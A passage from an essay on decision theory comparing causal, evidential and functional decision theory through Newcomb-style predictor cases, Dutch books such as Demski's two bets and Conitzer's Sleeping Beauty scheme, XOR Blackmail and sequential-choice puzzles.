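| All in B | 40% | 20% | $20 |
| $50 in each | 20% | Does not apply | $50 |

The causal expected utility of entering Room 2 is 0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, which is less than $35. On these figures, the Frustrater correctly predicts the agent's box only 64% of the time. Yet if the agent found himself in Room 2 with the same credences about the money, he would value each box at 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50 and turn down the $40 envelope.

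Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is being disposed to take a box once he is in Room 2, and that given this disposition he is not mistaken to choose Room 1, because $35 is the better prospect. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think the later choice causes the trouble. Spencer's view makes the objection uncomfortable for causalists, because someone who knows he always follows CDT has the same reason as the man with the lesion to protect himself from his own choices.

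The two cases differ in what the agent gives up. In Two Rooms, he leaves with $35 when he could have had $40, but he never pays any of his own money. Spencer bases his argument on the principle that CDT violates, and does not think that being exploitable over time is enough to refute CDT.

The agent would avoid the conflict if it could choose a whole plan at the door, such as "enter Room 2 and take box A". At least one such plan has a causal expected utility of $50 or more, so the agent would prefer Room 2. Spencer replies that the agent can choose only a room at the door, not a whole plan.

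Another way is to change how CDT handles suppositions. Some causalists use *imaging*, in which supposing an act means moving the credence in each possible world to the most similar worlds where the agent performs the act. Lewis's version leaves the calculation above unchanged. A rival version splits the moved credence equally between taking A and taking B, however likely the agent is to take each. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect and the agent has credence r that he will enter Room 2. That credence adds almost nothing to the value of Room 2, while the moved credence, 1 − r, adds $50 per unit, so Room 2 is worth about $50(1 − r). At r = 30% this equals $35, and the agent is indifferent between the rooms. This still violates the principle, which requires him to prefer Room 2.

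### Demski's two bets

These schemes depend on a predictor that works against the agent. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has a more general argument, in which a bookmaker exploits any gap between the causal and the conditional expectation of an act. For an act a, let

c = E[U | do(a)]  and  e = E[U | a]

where U is the agent's utility in the original problem, and let p be his credence, just before he decides, that he will do a. If c and e differ and p is above zero, the bookmaker can proceed in two steps:

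1. Before the decision, she sells the agent a bet B for a price of 2d. If he does a, the bet pays him c − U when c is greater than e, or U − c when c is less than e. A negative payment means that he pays her. If he does anything else, the bet is void.
2. As he decides, she offers to buy the bet back for d.

In advance, the agent uses ordinary conditional credences about what will happen if he does a. The bet is therefore worth p × |c − e| to him, and he buys it for 2d if 2d is less than this. When he decides, he evaluates a causally, so his expectation of U is c and the expected payment is c − c = 0. If he does anything else, the bet is void and pays nothing. Whichever act he considers, he would rather have d than the bet, so he sells it back for d and has lost d overall.

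Gallow's two doors, with $100 behind the one that an 80% reliable predictor does not expect the agent to open, give a numerical example. If the agent thinks he is equally likely to open either, the black door has a causal value of $50 and a conditional value of $20. The bookmaker's bet pays him $50 if he opens the black door and finds nothing, and costs him $50 if he opens it and finds the money. In advance he values it at

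0.5 × (0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50) = $15

so he will buy it for $10. At the doors, he considers opening the black one and gives the money an even chance of being behind it, so the bet is now worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $50 = $0. He sells it back for $5, and the bets have cost him $5 whichever door he opens.

As it stands, the scheme has the same weakness as the refund for a returned box. An agent who looks ahead will realise that he would resell the bet at a loss, and won't buy it. In an earlier version of the argument, Demski fixes this by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. The same change works here. The bookmaker offers $5 for bet B at the doors even if the agent doesn't have one. If an agent without the bet accepts, he must pay the bookmaker whatever B pays.

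| In advance | At the doors | Value of the bets, as he sees it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B for $10 | Sell B for $5 | −$5 for certain |
| Do not buy | Sell B for $5 | −$10 on average |
| Do not buy | Do not sell | $0 for certain |

The agent knows he will sell at the doors, because he will then see the $5 as free money. He estimates in advance that this sale will cost him $10 on average, so he buys the bet first to cancel it out. As in the Opt-Out scenario, he accepts a certain loss to avoid a larger expected loss from his own later choice.

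To set up the bets, the bookmaker uses only c, e and p, all of which the agent knows. She doesn't have to know which act he will choose.

A causalist might say that the agent has a good reason to change his mind, because by the time he acts he has learned what he is doing. Demski answers that the agent has observed nothing new, and that considering an act does not tell him that he will perform it. Even if he did learn something, he would sell the bet whatever he learned. Someone who can foresee that he will want to sell a bet whatever happens has a reason not to buy it.

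Demski concludes from the argument that whatever method an agent uses to work out the consequences of its acts, the results should match its conditional expectations, at least for acts it might actually perform. He does not take the argument to establish EDT.

### When the act has no chance of happening

The argument does not apply to an act that the agent is certain he will not perform. The bet would be worth nothing in advance, and e would be undefined because it would be conditional on something with probability zero. A convinced two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe. The causal and conditional values of two-boxing are both $101,000 for him, and they differ only for one-boxing, which he is certain he will not do.

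If the agent has a little doubt about what he will do, the bookmaker can make money from it. Suppose he is 1% confident that he will one-box. He then gives the million a 10.8% probability of being in the box, so one-boxing has a causal value of $108,000 and a conditional value of $900,000. A bet on the difference is worth 0.01 × $792,000 = $7,920 to him in advance. The maximum loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable, so even a large gap between the two values can lose him little if the act is very unlikely.

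A causalist could say that agents who follow a fixed rule should know what they will do. Demski replies that realistic agents often can't work out their own choice before they make it. He adds that CDT is supposed to be advice for everyone, including people who aren't sure they will follow it.

Where no option is ratifiable, as with the two doors and the Adversarial Offer, a follower of CDT also can't be certain both of his act and that he follows CDT, because becoming certain of his act would make him want to switch. The reply therefore works for a causalist in Newcomb's problem but not in the cases that are hardest for CDT.

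The source of the agent's uncertainty also affects whether its loss is sure. Many learning programs occasionally act at random to explore. Suppose such a program intends to take its best act but has a small chance of being diverted to act a. It buys a bet on a and plans to resell it as part of its intended act. If random exploration takes over, the resale may not happen, and the program keeps a bet that pays out in exactly this case, so its loss is not sure. Demski accepts that this program avoids a sure loss, but he thinks CDT is still bad advice for it, because CDT ranks a with the resale above a alone.

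### When the bets change the choice

The scheme also requires that the bets not change the agent's choice or probabilities. A bet on the agent's own act could change them by giving it a reason to perform that act. Demski avoids this by making the stakes very small, for example by multiplying every payment by 0.001, so that they can't outweigh the agent's original reasons for choosing. Even a very small stake could break an exact tie, such as the one between the two doors. The tie remains in this case because, at the moment of choice, the agent values the bet at zero for either door and can resell it whichever door it chooses.

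Ordinary Dutch books also assume that betting has no side effects. Buying a ticket on tomorrow's rain, for example, doesn't affect the weather. Demski admits that the assumption is less obvious for acts under the agent's control, and that different laws of probability might apply to them, though he doesn't know what those laws would be.

A critic pressed this point with an example about cosmic rays. A machine can take a left path, worth 0 units of utility, or a right path, worth −10. It will almost certainly go left. If it goes right, the likely reason is that a cosmic ray has hit its circuits, which costs another 1,000 units. Going right therefore has a causal value of −10 and a conditional value of about −1,010. The critic argued that to exploit this gap, a bookmaker would have to offer enough money to make the machine go right. But then going right would be the sensible choice and no longer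 a sign of a cosmic ray, so the gap would disappear. The critic concluded that the argument works in cases like Death in Damascus but not in general.

Demski replied with bets too small to change the machine's path. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, and that a ray sends the machine right. The bookmaker makes two offers:

- Before the choice, the machine can pay one millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if a ray hits and it goes right. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the machine accepts.
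- During the choice, it can receive a tenth of a millionth of a unit if it agrees to pay 2 units in the same event. When it evaluates going left, it supposes that it does go left, so the event seems impossible and it accepts.

The two payments of 2 units cancel out, leaving the machine with a loss of 0.0000009 units, and at no point did it have a reason to go right.

This reply depends on what counts as the machine's act. If the act is moving along a path, supposing that the machine goes left rules out a ray sending it right. But a causalist can say that the machine controls only its decision and that a ray may interfere afterwards, so deciding to go left leaves a one-in-a-million chance of going right. On this view, the second bet has an expected cost of two millionths of a unit and brings in only a tenth of a millionth, so the machine refuses it.

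That defence is reasonable for cosmic rays, because the interference comes between the decision and the movement. It doesn't help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, because the seller's prediction correlates with the buyer's decision itself, so the buyer can't remove the correlation by describing his act more narrowly.

### How a future-directed CDT becomes EDT

If these losses come from ignoring what an act will reveal, an obvious remedy is for the agent to keep reasoning causally but ask what he would believe about an act's consequences once he learned that he was performing it. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper proved a result that makes this remedy hard to distinguish from EDT. Fusco explains and extends their proof in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*.

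Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses credences in counterfactual conditionals. Write a □→ s for "if I did a, s would result". An act's value is then

Σ Cr(a □→ s) · Val(s and a)

where Cr is the agent's credence and the sum runs over the possible states s. The future-directed version replaces Cr(a □→ s) with Cr(a □→ s | a), the credence that the agent would have in the conditional after learning that he does a.

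The philosopher Andy Egan used a case called Murder Lesion to argue for taking such future beliefs into account. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him, and she thinks her aim is probably good. But a brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. If she learned that she was going to shoot, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and would miss. Ordinary CDT recommends shooting because it uses her present confidence in her aim, but Egan thinks she should not shoot. He still agrees with causalists that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

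The lemma shows that Cr(a □→ s | a) is equal to Cr(s | a). The proof is short:

1. By the definition of conditional credence, Cr(a □→ s | a) = Cr((a □→ s) and a) / Cr(a).
2. If the agent actually does a, then "if I did a, s would result" is true exactly when s is true.
3. The numerator is therefore Cr(s and a), and the whole fraction is Cr(s | a).

The second step follows from modus ponens and *conditional excluded middle*. By modus ponens, if a and a □→ s are both true, then s is true. By conditional excluded middle, either s would result from a or not-s would. Suppose a and s are both true but a □→ s is false. Then not-s would result from a, by conditional excluded middle. Since a is true, modus ponens makes not-s true, which contradicts the assumption that s is true.

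The future-directed theory thus uses the same weights as EDT and always gives the same advice. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who is 56.25% confident that he would find money in B1 lowers this to 25% when he assumes he buys B1, so he values the purchase at −$0.25 and refuses. In Newcomb's problem, someone who is 50% confident that one-boxing would yield the million raises this to 90% when he assumes he one-boxes, so he takes one box. Egan therefore can't use this theory to advise Mary against shooting while also recommending two-boxing.

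Causalists have reason to doubt conditional excluded middle. Suppose a fair coin is never flipped. The principle implies that either "if flipped, it would have landed heads" or "if flipped, it would have landed tails" is true, although nothing favours one over the other. Lewis rejected the principle for this reason and used conditionals about chances instead, such as "if I flipped the coin, the chance of heads would be 50%". Fusco shows that this change doesn't prevent the collapse. If the agent does a, then the chances that would hold if he did a are the chances that do hold. So conditioning on a again gives him the evidential weights.

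A related theory has met the same fate. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed to weight each consequence by the probability, given the act, that the act causally influences that consequence. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, applies her formula to a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. The probability of cancer is 60% given smoking and 20% given quitting, and the outcomes have these values:

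| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

Smoking doesn't cause cancer here, so Edgington wanted her theory to recommend it. But each outcome combines a length of life with the pleasure of smoking or its absence. Smoking causes the pleasure, so it counts as influencing the whole outcome "short life with the pleasure of smoking" whenever that outcome occurs. The formula gives smoking 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same figures as EDT, so it recommends quitting. Edgington reached the opposite result by considering only smoking's effect on length of life, but Mohajeri argues that this doesn't follow her own general formula.

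Fusco describes two ways for a causalist to respond. One is to say that the appeal to future beliefs was evidential reasoning, which causalists already had grounds for rejecting in Newcomb's problem. The other, which Fusco prefers but does not fully defend, is to deny that people should update on conditionals about chance by ordinary conditioning. Conditioning clearly fails for some sentences. Someone who gives rain a credence of zero and then accepts that it might rain should raise that credence, but conditioning can never raise a credence from zero. If conditionals about chance are similar, the proof may not apply to them.

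Neither response would keep the buyer from paying the 20 cents in the Opt-Out scenario. To value Tuesday's offer on Monday, he needs only his credences about the seller's prediction and about which box he will buy given that prediction. He doesn't have to update any conditional about what would happen if he acted differently.

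## Whether losing over a sequence of choices is irrational

The buyer who pays 20 cents to avoid the Adversarial Offer ends up poorer than if he had refused both of the seller's offers. This shows that he is irrational only if a rational person could never make a series of choices whose result is certainly worse than another he could have had. Spencer rejects CDT but thinks a rational person could do this, and his example adds a bet to Newcomb's problem.

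### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed devised the case, called Newcomb Insurance, for his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Spencer's version, a transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box. If she predicted that he would take both, it holds a $50 debt, which he must repay. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

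| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable. Whichever boxes the agent took, betting that the predictor was right is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15, and betting that the predictor was wrong is worth −$15. CDT and EDT both recommend the first bet.

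A follower of CDT foresees this when he chooses his boxes. If he takes both, he will lose $15 for certain. If his credence that the opaque box holds $50 is p, he expects 75p − 125(1 − p) = 200p − 125 dollars from taking only that box, which is better than −$15 only if p is above 0.55. At p = ½ he expects to lose $25 that way, so he takes both boxes, bets on the predictor and loses $15. He would have gained $25 for certain by taking only the opaque box and betting against the predictor.

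A follower of CDT doesn't lose money here if he starts out expecting to take only the opaque box. He is then 90% confident that it holds $50, so he values taking it at $55 and sticks to his plan. An evidential decision maker also takes only the opaque box, bets on the predictor and expects $55.

Ahmed attacks the usual argument for two-boxing, which says that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. He argues that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts. But followers of CDT violate the sequential principle in Newcomb Insurance, because taking both boxes and betting on the predictor pays $40 less than the sure gain in either column. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to hold the principle for single acts either.

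The evidential decision maker also breaks the sequential principle, since taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would have paid her $60 more in either column than her actual choices. But evidentialists already reject the principle for single acts when they take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the result is awkward only for causalists.

### An agent controls only its present act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on Ahmed's book. He thinks the principle for single acts is sound because people should make the most of the situation they are in. When the agent chooses his boxes, he does not control his later bet, so he should treat it like another person's act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Neither can bring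 that about alone, and a causalist does not blame either for defecting.

Schwarz admits that the case is still puzzling. The agent's goals don't change between the boxes and the bet, and nothing relevant seems to happen. Yet if the agent chose his boxes and his bet together, CDT would never permit him to bet on the predictor, since each row of the table with that bet is worse than some other row. Schwarz answers that the two situations differ because choosing both acts together gives the agent control that he lacks when he chooses them one at a time.

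More control can even leave him worse off. In Ahmed's original figures, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 or nothing. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of tossing a coin to choose the boxes, and assumes that the predictor foresees everything except how the coin lands. An agent who chooses one step at a time can settle on taking the opaque box and betting on the predictor, which gets him $125. An agent who chooses both acts together can't settle on that plan, because taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would look $50 better. Instead he tosses the coin, bets against the predictor and averages $75.

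A reader named Dmitri replied to Schwarz's post with a harder case. The agent takes box A, B or C. He can then keep his box or pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A perfect predictor has filled the boxes according to which one he will finally hold:

| Box the predictor expected him to end up with | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
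| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose he takes A. He can now end up only with A or B, so the predictor must have expected one of these. In both rows B is worth $100 more than A, so if he follows CDT, he pays $60 to swap. But the predictor expected him to end up with B, so B is empty. He loses $60, and would have lost nothing by keeping A or by taking B at the start. The same thing happens whichever box he starts with.

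Schwarz replied that a rational agent would be unable to settle on a box at the first stage. He said the agent should not swap if the predictor couldn't foresee how this indecision would end. He agreed that the agent would have to swap if the predictor could foresee it, and called that case "still worrying".

### Two time-slices in a prisoner's dilemma

Spencer, drawing on unpublished work by Ahmed, treats the agent in Newcomb Insurance as two players, an earlier self who chooses the boxes and a later self who places the bet. Both want the sequence with the highest causal expected utility, but they have different credences. The earlier self thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold $50 or the debt. The later self knows which boxes he took, so he is 90% confident that the predictor foresaw that choice.

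| | Later self bets she was right | Later self bets she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes the opaque box only | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The first figure in each cell is the sequence's value to the earlier self, and the second is its value to the later self. The earlier self gains $10 by taking both boxes, whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whatever the earlier self did. They end up with −$15 each, although both would have preferred the $25 in the top right cell. Spencer finds neither choice irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent can be exploited over time.

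This does not rescue CDT in Two Rooms, where the agent takes $35 in Room 1 to avoid facing the Frustrater in Room 2. If he thinks the two boxes there are equally likely to hold the $100, his earlier and later selves both value entering Room 2 and taking a box at $50. They both value entering and taking the envelope at $40. Both selves therefore rank every sequence through Room 2 above Room 1, so a conflict between them can't explain why he chooses Room 1. Spencer thinks this makes the agent's preference for Room 1 even more puzzling.

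The Opt-Out scenario fails the same test. On the credences used earlier, the buyer's Monday self and Tuesday self both assign a value of 69 cents to refusing to pay and then buying a box, $0 to refusing both offers, and −20 cents to paying to opt out. Yet he chooses the last of these, the worst sequence by both selves' valuations, because on Monday he doesn't treat Tuesday's purchase as his to choose.

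Schwarz's reply about control applies to the Opt-Out scenario, because the buyer can't control on Monday what he will do on Tuesday. The reply justifies paying the 20 cents only if he has to accept that he will make the later purchase. Both sides agree that the later bet in Newcomb Insurance is sensible, but CDT's critics dispute that the later purchase in the Opt-Out scenario is, so the reply doesn't answer their main objection.

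### Evidential agents also pay to bind themselves

EDT also has inconsistencies. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If an EDT agent sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so the agent takes both, as a CDT agent would. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty.

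Before she looks, she would like to be someone who takes one box. Let the predictor be 99% accurate, and assume that everyone takes both boxes on finding the second one empty. These are the averages for the two policies:

One box if both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes in any case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She would therefore pay up to about $979,000 to bind herself to the first policy, if the predictor foresees the commitment too. Oesterheld and Conitzer infer that evidentialists would be hypocritical to condemn CDT for every such change of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Functional Decision Theory* that an evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold. When she can't see the boxes, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box.

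If she had kept her money and then acted as the commitment required, she would have been richer by the fee, whatever the boxes contain. Like the Opt-Out buyer, she pays to prevent a choice that she could simply not make. But she usually ends up with most of a million dollars, while he ends up with less money than he started with.

### XOR Blackmail

An evidential agent can also lose money that she already had. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay, and explains this rule in the letter. The case is called XOR Blackmail after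 the logical operation "exclusive or".

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, an evidential decision maker reasons that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she does. She would much rather learn that she has lost $1,000 than that she has termites, so she pays. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

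Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Before any letter arrives, an evidential decision maker would therefore pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that she pays when the letter arrives even if she has perfect insight into her own motives, so the tickle defence does not apply.

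Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem does not show he was right, because some other theories also recommend taking one box. XOR Blackmail separates the theories better, because a theory can recommend one-boxing without recommending payment, as Soares and Levinstein show.

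An evidentialist can answer that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose only $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Payers do worse only when the comparison also includes people who received no letter.

### Yankees v. Red Sox

The same issue arises in a bet that Frank Arntzenius devised. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose.

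An evidential decision maker bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. She averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. Without the announcement, the evidential decision maker would have bet on the Yankees too. Since she knows that hearing it will lead her to bet on the Red Sox, she would pay up to $1.40 to avoid it.

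Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that EDT violates this standard while ordinary CDT does not. But in the everyday sense of regret, CDT violates it too, because the buyer in the Adversarial Offer foresees that he will regret his purchase.

Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that a theory should be judged by the results the agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once she has heard that she will win, the Red Sox bet has the better foreseeable return. Schwarz, in a post on this part of Ahmed's book, objects that this standard already assumes EDT, because it measures expected return by conditional credences. His own standard compares only agents who face the same facts outside their control, and it favors two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. He admits that it is no more neutral than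 Ahmed's. In his view, arguments about which agents end up richer always beg the question, because each theory implies its own view of which agents face the same choice.

A sure loss is harder to explain away by changing the comparison, because the agent loses whatever the facts are. Vincent Conitzer found a scheme that guarantees a loss for agents that follow evidential decision theory.

### A Dutch book from the Sleeping Beauty problem

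In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should assign a probability of ½ to heads, and "thirders" say ⅓.

Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she takes a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She loses 5 overall whether the coin lands heads (15 − 10) or tails (10 + 10 − 15). A halfer who follows CDT finds every bet fair, and a bookmaker could make each one attractive to her by slightly improving its terms.

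An evidential halfer avoids this loss by refusing the bet. If she accepts it on waking, she concludes that she accepts it at every awakening, so she would lose 20 on tails. She therefore values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to Dutch books in cases of this type. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this connection to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is not a suitable theory for the problem.

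Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption. The experimenters now always wake her on both days, still without any memory of Monday on Tuesday, and the room has a different colour each time. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The four possibilities are equally likely:

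| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| White, then grey | White | Grey |
| White, then opposite | White | Black |
| Black, then opposite | Black | White |
| Black, then grey | Black | Grey |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out only the last row, and each of the other three rows contains one white awakening. She gives each of these three a credence of ⅓, whether she is a halfer or a thirder, so her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is ⅔. The same holds for black rooms.

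The bookmaker offers two bets:

- On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if the second coin lands grey. It is worth ½ × 42 − 20 = 1, so she buys it whichever decision theory she follows.
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if the second coin lands "opposite". This bet wins 9 or loses 24.

In a white room, a follower of CDT values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential decision maker sees that she has the same reasons in white and black rooms, so accepting in one is strong evidence that she accepts in the other. If the coin landed "opposite", she faces both rooms and wins 18 in total. If it landed grey, she bets once and loses 24. She therefore values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts it.

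| | Second coin lands grey | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She loses 2 for certain. Before going to sleep, she would have wanted to refuse the waking bets, since accepting them all has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased sample. In a white room, she counts what she would win by betting in a black room, but she has already ruled out the one case in which betting in a black room loses.

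She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that a brain scan could have shown her that room colour has no influence on her decisions. Even an imperfect link can be enough. If accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by r, the waking bet is worth ⅔ × 9(1 + r) − 8 = 6r − 2, so she accepts whenever r is above ⅓.

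The bookmaker needs no inside information. He could sleep and wake alongside Beauty, lose his memory as she does, and tell her his whole strategy in advance. Conitzer also removes the memory loss by replacing Beauty with two psychological twins, one for white rooms and one for black, who share a bank account and cannot communicate. If they follow EDT, their account also loses 2. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because a joint loss less clearly shows that either twin is irrational.

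Conitzer calls the result a serious blow to EDT, but it applies only when an act is evidence about similar acts by the same agent or a twin. It does not seem to apply when the act is evidence about a predictor's forecast. An evidentialist might restrict EDT to cases involving predictors, though Conitzer doubts this can be done coherently. The result also doesn't help a causalist with the Adversarial Offer, which evidential agents refuse.

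### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to avoid the losses of both rivals. In FDT, the agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other parties may also be computing, as two calculators on opposite sides of the world can compute the same sum. It asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Where CDT applies the do-operator to the physical decision, FDT compares values of

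E[U | do(F = d)]

where F is the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its beliefs and observations. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction by anyone who predicts by modelling that procedure. It does not imagine changes in things that merely correlate with its choice.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore recommends taking one box. In XOR Blackmail, it recommends refusing to pay, because a different output would change whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, it recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million, because a procedure that took both boxes would probably have been shown an empty box. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect FDT to refuse the boxes in the Adversarial Offer as well. An FDT agent has no reason to pay for a commitment, because it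 already acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to act.

A drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) is that an agent following it sometimes accepts a loss it could avoid at the moment of choice. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who demands $1,000 not to release secrets, which would cost the victim $1,000,000. She blackmails only people she expects to pay, but occasionally misjudges someone. Someone who always pays loses $1,000, while someone who always refuses loses $900 on average if the chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer is 0.09%. Under FDT, a victim who has already received the letter should therefore refuse, even though he knows that the blackmailer misjudged him and that refusing will cost him $1,000,000.

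In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that someone should pay a blackmailer $1 if paying once would save him from ruin and he will never face a similar threat again. Schwarz calls advice to refuse insane. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed. He concedes that he can't prove this from neutral premises. He also grants that an engineer might want to build agents that refuse, but suggests building agents that follow causal decision theory and have enough pride to prefer ruin to submission.

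He disputes that FDT agents reliably do better. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. Because he prefers a miserable existence to none, FDT recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and would be happier without them.

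Schwarz objects on technical grounds that a function's output is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means supposing something impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the false supposition that FDT recommends two boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of such suppositions and rely on a diagram of what depends on what. Soares and Levinstein add that the theory needs an account of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, which it also lacks. FDT gives attractive answers where the dependencies seem obvious, but it is not yet a complete rule that one could test against every bookmaker.

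### Whether CDT's change of mind is worse

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some changes of mind are harmless, but they consider the one in the Opt-Out scenario much more serious, for two reasons. It leads to a Dutch book, and nothing happens between the two choices that could justify it. Looking for such an event in the other cases gives this comparison:

| Case | Theory | What happens before the change of mind |
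|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT | The predictor studies the agent |
| Newcomb Insurance | CDT | The agent learns which boxes he took |
| Transparent Newcomb | EDT | The agent sees what the boxes contain |
| XOR Blackmail | EDT | The letter arrives |
| Yankees v. Red Sox | EDT | The agent hears whether she will win |
| Conitzer's Dutch book | EDT | Beauty wakes and sees the colour of the room |
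| Opt-Out | CDT | Nothing that bears on the boxes |

The second reason is sound in the Opt-Out scenario, where the buyer learns nothing about the boxes by refusing to pay. But in Newcomb Insurance, the agent's first choice changes his credence that the opaque box holds $50 from 50% to 10% or 90%. This is why a critic of CDT such as Spencer can excuse the loss in Newcomb Insurance.

A causalist could say that something does change overnight, because on Tuesday the buyer gains control of the purchase. The two sides are then back to their disagreement in Newcomb's problem, about whether control over an act is a reason to stop treating it as evidence. A committed causalist can accept the change of mind, and the sure loss that comes with it, for the same reason that he takes two boxes.

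The first reason distinguishes less between the theories, because EDT is also open to a Dutch book, Conitzer's scheme. That scheme also shows that new information does not always excuse a change of mind. Beauty can work out on Sunday that she will accept the bet in any white or black room, and that accepting it will complete a sure loss. Dmitri's boxes show the same for CDT. The agent learns which box he took, but he would have paid to swap whichever box it was.

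CDT's inconsistency is worse in one respect, because it arises without new information, but both theories can lead to a sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution in judging theories by sequences of choices. They add that someone who rejects all evidence from such sequences still has to deal with the original Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer chooses only once.

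## Whether the agent can escape by being unpredictable

The seller in the Adversarial Offer profits only if she predicts the buyer's choice better than chance. A causalist can accept the arithmetic and still reply that a careful follower of CDT would be too hard to predict, or could become so by tossing a coin.

### How well a predictor could do

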